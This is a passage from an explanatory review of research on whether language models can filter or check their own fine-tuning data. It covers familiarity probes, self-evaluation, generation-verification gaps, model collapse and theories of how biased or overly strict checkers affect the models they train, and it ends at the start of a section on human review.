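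With 10,000 new places, the researchers also varied how closely the names resembled real ones. Performance fell by 10.3 points when the names fully resembled real ones, 7.2 points when one piece of each name was replaced with random characters, 3.8 when two pieces were replaced, and 2.1 when the names were entirely random identifiers.

To explain this, the researchers treat the model's factual memory as a store in which each subject has a vector, called its key. Learning a new fact changes the score of each possible answer to a question about an old subject:

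change in score = learning rate × answer term × key overlap

The answer term depends on how the possible answer relates to the newly learned one. The key overlap is the dot product of the two subjects' keys, and it is large when the model represents the subjects similarly. Bergadena's key is close to Milan's, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. A random identifier's key overlaps little with Milan's, so teaching the model a fact about the identifier barely affects its answer for Milan. The account predicts which facts are at greater risk, but not the exact number of errors.

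If interference of this kind is the cause, a developer can reduce it without removing the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass and froze a copy. They then continued training on all the facts, with a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the copy:

loss = ordinary training loss + λ × divergence from the frozen copy

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this method, called self-distillation, the model learned almost as many new facts as before, but its accuracy on old facts fell by only 2 points instead of about 15. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses, the method reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7. When new facts were not wanted, updating only the attention layers (the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another) let the model learn the question format while keeping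 93% accuracy on old facts.

This is a serious challenge to filtering by familiarity. Unfamiliar facts cause harm under ordinary fine-tuning, but changing the training method removed most of that harm without discarding any correct data.

### Choosing claims with a probe

The experiments so far used correct or invented facts, so they did not show whether a developer should accept errors in the training data if the content is more familiar to the model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* tests this with Mistral-7B, Llama-2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B on three kinds of long closed-book answer: biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms.

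For the biographies, the researchers took 7,207 people with Wikipedia pages and prepared two sources of training text: the opening section of each person's page, which they treated as wholly correct, and ten biographies per person written by the model. One filter used MiniCheck to compare claims with the person's Wikipedia page, and the other used the probe on the model's hidden states.

The probe removed more claims than MiniCheck, and the researchers had noticed that answer length affected factuality. To control for length, they counted how many claims survived for each training sample under all four combinations of source and filter, then cut every version to the smallest count. For example, if 14, 11, 9 and 6 claims survived, each version kept six. They kept the claims that the probe or MiniCheck scored highest or, for the plain Wikipedia text, the first claims. They also made a control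 version with the same number of generated claims chosen at random.

The table shows Mistral-7B's results on biographies of people who were not in the training data. The percentage of supported claims excludes answers in which the model refused.

| Training text | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
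| Wikipedia, filtered by the probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Generated, claims chosen at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Generated, filtered with documents | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Generated, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The best model was trained on the generated biographies that the probe had filtered, even though MiniCheck found support for only 85.6% of their claims, compared with 100%, by definition, in the biographies that MiniCheck had filtered. The probe also improved the Wikipedia training set, which supposedly contained no errors. Both results fit the idea that a model learns more from claims it already has some basis for.

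Generated text filtered with a probe gave the highest factuality for all nine pairings of model and subject, but its lead over document-based filtering varied widely. The lead was 7.9 points for Mistral on medical terms but only 0.1 points for Llama-2 on plot summaries (59.2% against 59.1%), practically a tie. It was generally largest for people and titles that rarely appear in web text, which a model is least likely to know about.

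### How much of the gain comes from the model's judgement

Random selection raised the share of supported claims from 29.6% to 53.4%, about half of the total 47-point improvement, even though it ignored both accuracy and familiarity. Checking the generated claims against documents added another 16 points, and replacing the document check with the probe added the last 7. Random selection contributed less elsewhere, about a fifth of the total gain for the same model on medical terms. So the probe's advantage is fairly consistent, but it accounts for only a small part of the improvement over the untrained model.

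Much of the gain from random selection probably came from brevity and refusals. All the training texts were short, so the model learned to write short biographies. The researchers replaced any text that had no claims left with a refusal. They also matched the length of the versions, so a text left empty in one version presumably became a refusal in all of them.

Users of the model trained on probe-filtered text would see far fewer errors, but also less than half as much correct information. Multiplying the averages in the table suggests that the untrained model wrote about 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims per biography, while the trained model wrote about eight supported and two or three unsupported claims. The trained model also refused 29% of requests.

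The length control did not make the claims equally specific, either. The claims that only the probe accepted were shorter on average, and often vaguer, than those that only MiniCheck accepted. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, only the probe accepted the claim that he had died, while only MiniCheck accepted the claim that he had been a professor at the University of Halle. Two annotators later rated the level of detail in 100 biographies from the model trained on probe-filtered text, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.95, and one biography consisted of the sentence "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence." Some of the probe's lead may therefore come from teaching the model to make safer statements.

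The probe also does not measure the model's unaided judgement, because it was trained on MiniCheck's labels, which were based on documents. It may even have avoided some of MiniCheck's mistakes, since a simple classifier trained on many imperfect labels can sometimes be more accurate than the labels themselves. MiniCheck agreed with human labels on 83% of claims in a separate test. The study does not separate this possible correction of errors from the effect of familiarity. MiniCheck also graded the final models, and no person checked whether the ranking of the filters was right.

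This method is also very different from prompting a model to clean its own answers. The television-manual experiment, in which cleaning by Llama-3 appeared to make the trained model less factual, is therefore not a direct counterexample. But the probe's success is no reason to trust a model's written verdicts, because the researchers did not test them.

Unequal repetition also weakens the comparison between Wikipedia text and generated text. The researchers had ten generated biographies per person but only one Wikipedia text, so they trained on the Wikipedia data for ten times as many steps. Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts do most of their harm after many passes through the data, so the extra repetition may have made the Wikipedia text look worse than a shorter training run would have. This problem does not affect the comparison between the probe and MiniCheck on generated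 text.

The same researchers ran a smaller test on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions closer to ordinary question-answer data. Training on correct reference answers lowered Mistral's accuracy from 68.3% to 44.2%. Training on its own answers worked better, but filtering them with the probe had no advantage over document-based filtering. Accuracy was 72.9% with document-based filtering and 71.0% with the probe, a difference well within the variation between runs. The two methods were also close for Llama-2, at 65.8% with document-based filtering and 64.8% with the probe.

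Refusals again make the gain look larger than it was. After training on answers filtered with documents, Llama-2 refused 54% of the trivia questions, so it answered only about 30% of all the questions correctly. The untrained model never refused and answered 60.2% correctly.

Filtering by what a model already knows also cannot teach it anything new. If a company wanted a model to memorise facts about a product released last week, the probe would tend to reject those facts. The researchers acknowledge that in a field the model knows nothing about, the method might teach it to refuse every question. Such a model would make fewer false statements but would be of little use.

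### Familiar wording in grounded answers

With grounded answers, the model does not have to remember the facts, but familiarity could still matter because some phrasings of a question or answer are closer to the model's own output. Lewis and colleagues examined this with generated questions about the television manual.

The researchers took the 208 manual sections that the crowdsourced training questions referred to and had Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o each write two question-answer pairs per section, giving two training sets of 416 pairs. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each set. On the 50 manual test questions, the model trained on Llama's pairs had a FactScore of 0.9211 and the model trained on GPT-4o's pairs had 0.9116, a gap far too small to rank the two. Human raters judged 82 of 100 answers from the first model good and 78 from the second. On a larger test of the 534 crowdsourced questions,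 the order reversed, with 0.8883 for Llama's pairs and 0.8956 for GPT-4o's, but this difference was not significant either.

Data from the weaker model was about as useful as data from the stronger one. Lewis and colleagues suggest that its familiarity made up for its lower quality. They connect this to exposure bias, the mismatch that arises because a model learns to continue text from the training set but in use continues its own text. Training data that resembles the model's own output should reduce the mismatch.

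But GPT-4o cleaned both sets, which may have removed most of the difference in quality. Without a model trained on the uncleaned pairs, the result does not show that Llama-3 could have produced equally good training data on its own.

A second experiment varied familiarity more directly. For each manual passage, the researchers calculated how much more perplexing GPT-4o's pair was than Llama's:

ΔPP = PP(q_G, a_G | c) − PP(q_L, a_L | c)

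Here c is the passage, q_G and a_G are GPT-4o's question and answer, and q_L and a_L are Llama's. PP is the perplexity that untuned Llama-3 assigns to a pair when given the passage. A positive ΔPP means GPT-4o's pair is the less familiar of the two.

The researchers sorted the passages by ΔPP and made two blends, each with half its pairs from GPT-4o and half from Llama. If four passages had values of −2, −1, 1 and 4, the "best" blend would take GPT-4o's pairs for the first two and Llama's for the last two, and the "worst" blend would do the reverse. On the 534 crowdsourced questions, the model trained on the best blend scored 0.9103 (9.0% of claims unsupported), and the model trained on the worst scored 0.8826 (11.7% unsupported). This difference would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0011). The two models trained on pairs from a single source scored in between.

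This is better evidence that familiarity matters than the comparison of whole datasets, because both blends cover the same passages and contain equal shares of each generator's pairs. Even so, perplexity may reflect something else, such as simpler wording or answers that stay closer to the passage. The researchers also report only one score for each blend, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated.

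Because these were the same cleaned pairs, the result supports using familiarity to choose among pairs that have already passed a check, but not as a reason to keep wrong answers. This selection takes little compute because it only requires running the model over the data.

### Self-evaluation as a training signal

Developers can also use a model's judgement to rank its answers instead of filtering them. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, relied on the idea that judging an answer can be easier than producing one. They had Llama-2-7B write several biographies of the same person, and GPT-3.5-turbo split each into claims and wrote a question for every claim. Llama-2 then judged each claim, shown with its question, as "True" or "False". Each claim's score was the probability Llama-2 assigned to "True", and each biography's score was the average over its claims.

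The researchers used the highest-scoring biographies as preferred examples and the others as rejected ones. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones while limiting how much the model changes.

Plain self-evaluation raised the model's FactScore from 40.54% to 42.73%. The researchers had noticed that Llama-2 was overconfident about its own claims, so they also trained it to evaluate answers, using about 82,000 prompts with known correct answers. This raised the final FactScore to 46.50%, so more than half of the total gain depended on reference answers from outside the model.

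The accuracy of plain self-evaluation also varied by subject. Llama-2 scored the correct answer above a random wrong one 79.8% of the time on common-sense questions, but only 52.8% on medical exam questions, where guessing would achieve 50%. The extra training raised the medical figure to 60.4%.

The best FactScore also came with more errors. Wrong facts per biography rose from 12.65 to 14.44, but the share of correct facts still improved because correct facts rose by more, from 8.84 to 12.12.

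More recent work trains models to check an answer before giving it. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, built training examples that record each step of this check. The model first answers a trivia question. A larger model then writes a related question to test that answer. The first model answers the related question, then answers the original one again. The example ends with the answer if the model's two answers to the original question agree, and with a refusal if they conflict.

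Many of these examples contain wrong answers, which ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to repeat. The researchers therefore filter within each example by excluding the wrong answers from the training loss. The model still reads them as context and learns the steps that follow, including the check, but it isn't trained to reproduce the errors.

In one version, Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers fell from 22.0% to 10.0% of the questions, and its correct answers only from 77.0% to 74.7%. An older method, which trains the model to refuse questions it previously got wrong, reduced wrong answers further, to 6.9%, but also reduced correct answers to 64.3%. The gain was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, whose wrong answers fell from 14.8% to 9.7% and correct answers from 79.9% to 75.8%.

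The study also supports the idea that information about what a model knows is specific to that model. After training on its own examples, Gemma-2-9B refused about 15% of the questions. After training on examples from Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another developer, it refused only 1.5%. The researchers conclude that examples should come from the same family of models, but using the same family was not always enough. Gemma-2-2B refused at least a quarter of the questions after training on its own examples, but only 4.3% after training on examples from the larger Gemma-2-9B.

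However, Altinisik and colleagues also relied on outside checks to decide what was true. They used reference answers to identify which of the model's answers to the trivia questions were wrong, and two larger models to judge its answers to the follow-up questions. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes a set of Arabic-language AI systems, reports a similar five-step training procedure that also labels each initial response as correct or hallucinated.

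Other methods also take their standard of correctness from outside the model. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a model learns to state its confidence in each claim of a long answer, but a separate system first checks the claims against retrieved evidence and corrects the confidence labels. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to judge its own solutions also made it better at producing them. The training signal came from comparing the model's output with a reference. References are available for many mathematics problems but are often missing for the questions that developers most want a model to write answers to.

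## The view that checking helps only when it adds information

Self-evaluation worked best where reference answers or documents supplied part of the training signal. On a third view, this is because a checker can make data more accurate only if it adds information the generator lacked. A model that checks its own closed-book answers has the same knowledge it had when it wrote them. Suppose a model learned that a bridge opened in 1932, when it actually opened in 1934, and writes "1932" in a training answer. When asked whether 1932 is correct, the model relies on the same wrong date and approves the answer. If it rewrites the answer, it will probably put 1932 again.

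On this view, a checker's access to information matters more than its ability. A person who can look up the bridge could correct the date, and so could a model trained on better records, but a larger model that learned the wrong date from the same web pages could not.

The argument assumes that a model judges answers no better than it writes them, which is often false. Checking that a number solves an equation takes one substitution, while finding the number may take a page of algebra. A model's verdicts could therefore reveal information that its answers don't. Researchers have measured the extent of this in mathematics and factual questions.

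### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of a model's answers after filtering minus their accuracy before. The checker can be the generator itself or another model.

For example, a model answers one question 100 times and gets it right 60 times. A checker accepts 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 48 correct and 16 wrong answers. Accuracy rises from 60% to 48/64, or 75%, so the gap is 15 percentage points. Another checker accepts 80% of both the correct and the wrong answers. It discards a fifth of the data and keeps 48 correct and 32 wrong answers, so accuracy stays at 60% and the gap is zero.

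In general, if a share p of the answers is correct, and the checker keeps a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones, then

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b).

Whether filtering helps or hurts depends on a − b. A checker that accepts wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones does not improve the data, however strict it is, and one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate makes the data worse. Filtering also does not help when p is 0, because there are no correct answers to keep.

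Song and colleagues' definition compares answers to the same question and weights every question equally. It therefore excludes any gain in a dataset's accuracy that ordinary filtering gets from dropping whole questions the generator tends to get wrong.

The researchers measured the gap for models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with each model checking its own answers. Every model wrote 128 answers per question. In the simplest kind of check, the model then judged each answer in a single word, and the answer's score was the probability the model gave to "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". The table shows the gap, in percentage points, when the filter kept only the highest-scoring answers. The mathematics questions are school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and the factual ones are trivia questions from Natural Questions.

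| Model | Accuracy, mathematics | Gap, mathematics | Accuracy, facts | Gap, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | 7.42 | 21.2% | −1.15 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.61 | 26.8% | −1.99 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 4.66 | 29.1% | 0.79 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.38 | 41.5% | 0.28 |
| Llama-3 70B | 74.2% | 4.52 | 45.6% | 0.32 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 73.7% | 6.23 | 35.3% | 0.24 |

Most of the larger models improved by several points in mathematics. On factual questions, none of the 21 models gained as much as one point, and some lost about two. Every model got more than half of the factual questions wrong, so there was plenty of room to improve. Song and colleagues suggest that a model answers a trivia question correctly only if it learned the fact in training, and that judging an answer draws on the same knowledge.

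This is the most direct support for the view, but the factual test used only one-word verdicts. In mathematics, one-word verdicts were less reliable than checks in which the model first wrote a short justification. Qwen-1.5 14B lost 5.61 points with the one-word check and gained 1.79 with the justified one. The researchers don't report a justified check on the factual questions, so one might still have helped.

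Checking must also be easy for the particular model, not just in principle. Checking a completed 4-by-4 sudoku only requires looking for repeated digits. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of such puzzles and gained 17 points from filtering its own solutions, while Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% and gained nothing.

When Song and colleagues paired different models on the mathematics questions, the gap grew with the checker's size and shrank as the generator improved, because a better generator's errors are harder to spot. This supports using a stronger checker for mathematics, but they did not report the same comparison for factual questions.

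### Facts that a model recognises but cannot produce

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports that models often recognise a correct fact before they can produce it. This seems to contradict the finding that models cannot check their own facts, but the paper uses the term "generation-verification gap" for a different comparison, between how often a model answers a question correctly and how well it judges a statement that somebody else proposes.

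To control what the models had seen, the researchers invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories such as medicine and politics. One was that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded sentences per fact and fine-tuned eight open models on them, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families. They then tested each fact in three ways. For this example, they asked what the cure was, whether it was Hoibalbali, and whether it was a different, wrong substance. The models never saw these question formats in training.

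In every model family, models learned to judge the facts before they could state them. For a time, a model could judge a fact well above chance but almost never produce it. This gap usually closed with more training, although the smallest Phi model kept one throughout. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

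Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, using facts that the web covers to different degrees. The models did best on closing values of the S&P 500 share index, worse on basketball scores and worst on winning lottery numbers. They also did better on recent years than older ones. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time. It accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

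At those rates, if GPT 5.4 wrote 100 scores and got 50 right, filtering would keep 40 correct scores and 6 wrong ones, raising accuracy from 50% to 87%. But the researchers supplied the wrong scores in this test, and a model may well reject its own mistakes less often, since it wrote them because it rated them as likely. The model may also recognise mainly the scores it can already produce, in which case filtering would remove the games it gets wrong without supplying better answers. Either possibility would explain why these figures differ from the near-zero gaps on Natural Questions.

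Davidson and colleagues therefore weaken the strict claim that a model's verdict can never add anything to its answer. Checking would help a developer most with facts that appeared a few times in the model's training data, too few for the model to recall them reliably but enough for it to recognise them. The model can neither recall nor recognise facts that never appeared there.

The study also found that a model can go on accepting an out-of-date answer after learning the new one, so such a checker would tend to miss this kind of error. The researchers trained models on a version of each invented fact with a new answer. The models gave the new answer when asked for the fact, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to judge them. The commercial models showed the same weakness on music charts, which change weekly. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position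 in a neighbouring week than at rejecting another song from the top ten.

### Model collapse and the OLMo-2 experiments

If a checker adds no information, training on checked data amounts to training on unchecked data. Repeating this can lead to model collapse, the decline in quality of a model trained over several rounds on its own output. Each round passes on the errors of the model before it, and the text tends to lose variety. Researchers have proposed remedies including keeping the earlier data, mixing in real data and filtering the output.

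Some researchers report that models steadily improve through self-training, while others report collapse. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) noticed that reports of improvement usually involved capable models with carefully designed prompts and quality filters, while reports of collapse involved small models that generated text freely. They combined a capable model with a simple procedure to find out which difference mattered.

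The researchers used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, whose original training text is public. In each of up to three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and then trained on them. The researchers gave the model 0, 3 or 64 tokens of real text to start each passage. For the smaller model, they also tried three filters for one round. The model wrote three times as much text as needed, and they kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, as measured by the model itself. They tracked the average score on six benchmarks and the model's perplexity on its original training text.

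No setting improved the average score. With no real text at the start, the average fell over three rounds from 59.9 to 58.6 for the smaller model and from 65.3 to 63.6 for the larger. On Natural Questions, the smaller model's score fell from 29.0 to 26.0. By the third round, perplexity on the original text had also worsened in every setting. These losses are small, and the researchers report one run per setting, but the average score fell in every round of all six series.

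After one round, the smaller model scored 59.5 without a filter, and 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 with the low-, middle- and high-perplexity text. The best filter avoided the loss but produced no gain. This fits the view, since perplexity measures only how probable the text is under the model that wrote it. It is a limited test of self-cleaning, though, because the model was not used to judge whether its text was true.

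As a control, Nakamura and colleagues trained the same models on a billion tokens of real text from the corpus that OLMo-2's developers used for the next stage of training. The smaller model's score rose to 60.6, so the training settings did not cause its earlier decline. The larger model's score stayed at 65.3, above the 64.5 it reached after one round on its own text. Scores were not consistently related to the variety of the generated text. Its quality seemed to matter more. GPT-4o rated the real text better in most comparisons, and by a wider margin in later rounds.

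Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on outside intelligence that people build into the procedure through prompts, task selection and filters. They infer this by comparing their results with other people's. They did not test it by adding a well-designed prompt or an outside checker to their own procedure. Their models also continued ordinary text rather than answering questions, so the size of the decline is weak evidence about question-answer data.

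### How good a checker has to be

A checker that adds information need not be perfect. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how many mistakes it can make in a simple setting, where a model sorts items into two classes and trains on labels that another model generated. With unlimited data, the trained model learns the correct rule if the labels that survive filtering are mostly right. If a share e of the generated labels is wrong, and the checker keeps a share a of the correct labels and b of the wrong ones, this means

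(1 − e) × a > e × b, or equivalently e < 1 ÷ (1 + b/a).

The researchers call the right-hand side of the second inequality the breakdown point. Without a checker, a equals b, so the breakdown point is 1/2. The checker that keeps 80% of correct items and 40% of wrong ones raises it to 2/3, so training succeeds even if 60% of the generated labels are wrong. Above the breakdown point, the trained model learns the exact opposite of the correct rule.

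This tolerance of errors depends on one rule determining all the correct labels, so that a model can learn the rule from the correct majority. Closed-book facts benefit less from a correct majority. A thousand correct birth years don't show that another person's is wrong, and if that person appears in only one training item, no other item can correct the error.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a generator can pick out the good answers among its own, and found that their network's probabilities did not identify them. They trained a small network to compute the eigenvalues of matrices, a standard calculation in linear algebra. Its first answer was accurate to within 1% for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%.

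A language-model experiment seems to contradict this. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a set of news articles with human-written summaries, then used it to summarise all the articles. They selected summaries for further training in several ways and scored the resulting models with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. Selecting the summaries with the lowest perplexity under Llama-2 itself produced a better model than the original generator. Selecting with Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, did about as well as choosing at random.

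Feng and colleagues attribute the success of self-selection to the extra articles. The generator had trained on only an eighth of them, so new information could enter through the choice of articles even though no outside model judged the summaries. The probe in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* had learned from labels based on documents, so it too is only an apparent counterexample. The poor result for Llama-3 is also a reason for developers to choose a checker by how well its choices separate their generator's good answers from its bad ones, rather than by its general ability. They can estimate a and b on a small labelled sample before training anything.

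### What happens when the checker is biased

In Feng and colleagues' theory, the checker's mistakes scatter at random across the labels. A real checker may instead be wrong in a consistent direction, and a developer may use it for many rounds. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse this case using linear regression, where the model predicts a number y from inputs x:

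y = x · θ* + random noise.

The vector θ* contains the true coefficients, and the aim is to estimate them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the coefficients from a limited set of real examples.
2. Use the estimate to generate new pairs of x and y, with added noise.
3. Have a checker accept or reject each pair.
4. Estimate the coefficients again from the accepted pairs alone, and return to step 2.

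The checker has its own idea of the coefficients, θc, which the researchers call its knowledge centre. It accepts a pair if y is close enough to what θc predicts:

|y − x · θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc.

Here r sets how strict the checker is, ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector, and σc allows for ordinary noise. The model being trained receives only a yes or no for each pair, not θc or r. The checker's bias is the distance between θc and the true θ*.

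After one round, the expected squared error of the new estimate has three parts:

error = synthetic variance + verification variance + verification bias.

Synthetic variance comes from generating a limited number of random pairs. It is inversely proportional to the number of accepted pairs, so generating more can make it negligible. Verification variance comes from the original real examples, because a different sample would have given a different starting estimate. Filtering reduces this variance by pulling different starting estimates towards the same centre. Verification bias is the squared distance between the average new estimate and the truth, and it grows if the checker pulls estimates in the wrong direction. One round improves the model when it reduces variance by more than it adds bias.

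Suppose the model has one coefficient, a slope whose true value is 2. A small real sample gives an estimate of 1.8, and the checker's centre is 2.1. The generated points scatter around the line with slope 1.8. The checker rejects more points for being too low than for being too high, so fitting a new line to the accepted points moves the estimate up from 1.8 towards 2.1.

For repeated rounds, Yi and colleagues write each new estimate as a fixed function of the previous one plus sampling noise. The key step in their proof is that, with a checker, this function is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance to θc by at least a constant factor each round. If the number of accepted pairs keeps growing, the noise fades and the estimate converges to θc. Without a checker, the function returns the previous estimate unchanged, so extra data can limit the noise but nothing moves the model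 towards the truth. A stricter checker changes how fast the estimate converges but not the value it converges to.

The table continues the example with three different checkers. In this simplified version, each round halves the estimate's distance from the checker's centre, and there is no sampling noise. Each entry is the distance between the estimate and the true slope of 2.

| Checker's centre | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
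|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (unbiased) | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 2.1 (mildly biased) | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.100 |
| 3.0 (strongly biased) | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.850 | 0.925 | 1.000 |

With an unbiased checker, the model keeps improving, while a strongly biased checker makes it worse from the start. The mildly biased case is the most realistic and the easiest to misjudge, because the first rounds improve the model and later ones undo part of the improvement. In this example, the model ends up better than it began, but stopping after two rounds would have produced a better one. If the first estimate had been 1.95, closer to the truth than the checker's centre, the same checker would eventually have made the estimate worse.

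Yi and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. As the checker, they used a separate network trained to tell real images from generated ones, and they kept only the 10% of images of each digit that it rated most realistic. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better). With a checker trained on 60,000 real images, the best retrained generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Without a checker, quality deteriorated badly. Checkers trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, which stopped early or reversed.

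The strongest checker had learned from 120 times as many real images as the generator had at the start, so outside information clearly entered through yes-or-no decisions alone. This setup is much less like that of a developer whose generator and checker learned from largely the same web text.

The researchers also ran 15 rounds of news summarisation with SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. In each round, they kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written reference summaries. The model's scores rose and then levelled off, while without filtering they fluctuated around the starting point. But the filter used the reference summaries, so the experiment did not test a language model as judge, and the number of words a summary shares with a reference is only loosely related to whether the summary is true.

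A model that checks its own answers has no independent centre to pull towards. Song and colleagues ran such a loop on the school mathematics problems and found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model's single answers became more accurate, but the share of problems for which at least one of many attempts was correct fell. This decline disappeared when the true answers were used as the checker, but it remained when the 72-billion-parameter model was the checker, because the smaller model settled on wrong answers that the larger one accepted. This is close to what Yi and colleagues' theory predicts for a biased checker.

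Regression has one correct set of coefficients, but the researchers acknowledge that language may have no single "true model". Their theory is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of change than for choosing how many rounds a developer should run. It also covers only filtering, not repair.

### When stricter checking does not help

Even a checker that makes no mistakes can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, also use linear regression, but their checker measures each generated answer's error exactly and accepts the answer if the error is below a threshold. They therefore study how much a model can gain from a perfect checker, not the effects of bias. The gain depends on how the threshold compares with the model's typical error and with the random noise added to its answers, which corresponds roughly to sampling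 temperature in a language model.

| Situation | Effect when training updates the whole model |
|---|---|
| Threshold above the model's typical error | The inherited error falls only if the threshold is well below the noise |
| Threshold below the typical error, noise above it | Strict checking sharply reduces the inherited error |
| Threshold below the noise, noise below the typical error | The inherited error falls, but the accepted answers are fewer and less varied, which adds new error |
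| Noise below the threshold, threshold below the typical error | The inherited error hardly falls |

Noise is useful because it produces some answers that are better than the model's usual one, and the checker can pick them out. In the first three situations, once the threshold is below the noise, the inherited part of the squared error is roughly proportional to the fourth power of the ratio of threshold to noise, so halving the ratio cuts that part to about a sixteenth. With almost no noise, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, and the checker can only select the questions that the model already answers well. Training on those does little to correct the others. The same would apply to a question-answer dataset with one generated answer per question, where a filter can drop a bad answer but has no better one to keep.

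If training updates only part of the model, a very strict threshold for accepting answers can increase the error. The fixed part keeps its mistakes, which interfere with fitting the rest, and the interference is worse when few answers are accepted. If training updates the whole model over repeated rounds, a strict enough threshold shrinks the original error by a constant factor each round, down to a minimum set by the number of generated answers.

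Sheen and Zhou tested this on human ratings of how similar two sentences are. They fitted a linear model to 2,048 rated pairs, generated 32,000 new ratings by adding noise to its predictions, and accepted those close enough to the human rating. The error on new pairs was lowest at an intermediate threshold, whether they updated all the coefficients or half of them. It was also lowest at an intermediate level of noise. When they held the number of accepted ratings constant, a strict threshold worked best, which suggests that much of the harm from a strict threshold came from losing data.

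As in the summarisation test, the checker had the human answers. The results from Yi and colleagues and from Sheen and Zhou describe what a well-informed checker can do for a model. They don't establish whether a language model without reference answers is well informed enough.

### Adding information without a new model

The main reply to this view is that a checker can add information even if it has the same weights as the generator. The same model can be a better checker than it was a generator if it consults a document, compares several of its answers or uses more computation for the judgement.

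A document is the clearest example of added information. A model that recalls the wrong date for the bridge can still read the right one on a page and reject its own answer. But the page helps only if the generator did not have it or did not use it properly. In the television-manual experiment, the generator and both automated cleaners worked from the same section of the manual, so the cleaners could reread that section but had no new source. This fits the lack of a clear gain from GPT-4o's cleaning, but it does not explain why Llama-3's cleaning appeared to do harm. A checker that adds no information should leave accuracy about the same, so if the harm was real, Llama-3 must have chosen worse answers or written them.

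No experiment in *Mind the Gap* or *The Future of Facts* gave the checker a document. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model with a search tool still has to judge which retrieved texts to trust, and that language models write a growing share of those texts.

Comparing several answers adds no outside facts, but it shows how much the answers vary, which a single answer cannot. If a model gives the same date in 14 of 16 attempts, it is probably more confident of its answer than if it gives nine different dates. For the questions that PaLM 2-S answered correctly only some of the time in Gekhman and colleagues' tests, the most common answer could well be better than a randomly chosen one. Comparing answers could not recover the truth for questions it never answered correctly, although wide disagreement might at least give the developer a reason to discard them. If the model repeats the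 same wrong answer every time, agreement makes the error look more reliable.

Extra computation helps most when the checker can work the answer out. In mathematics, combining several kinds of check helped. With Qwen-2 7B, Song and colleagues measured gaps of 4.66, 2.36 and 1.97 points for three checks used separately, and 5.46 points when an answer had to pass all three. The evidence is less encouraging for factual questions. Davidson and colleagues had GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 reason more about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, but neither the accuracy of their answers nor their overall accuracy as judges changed meaningfully. With more reasoning, the GPT models accepted more of both the correct and the wrong statements.

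## The view that people must still review the data

A fourth view is that developers should keep people in the process. If checking helps most when the checker knows something the generator did not, people are an obvious source of that knowledge. Somebody also has to decide what an acceptable answer is. People need not read every item. A few of them can set the standard, read the items that models flag as doubtful, and check a random sample of the rest.

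### What people can contribute

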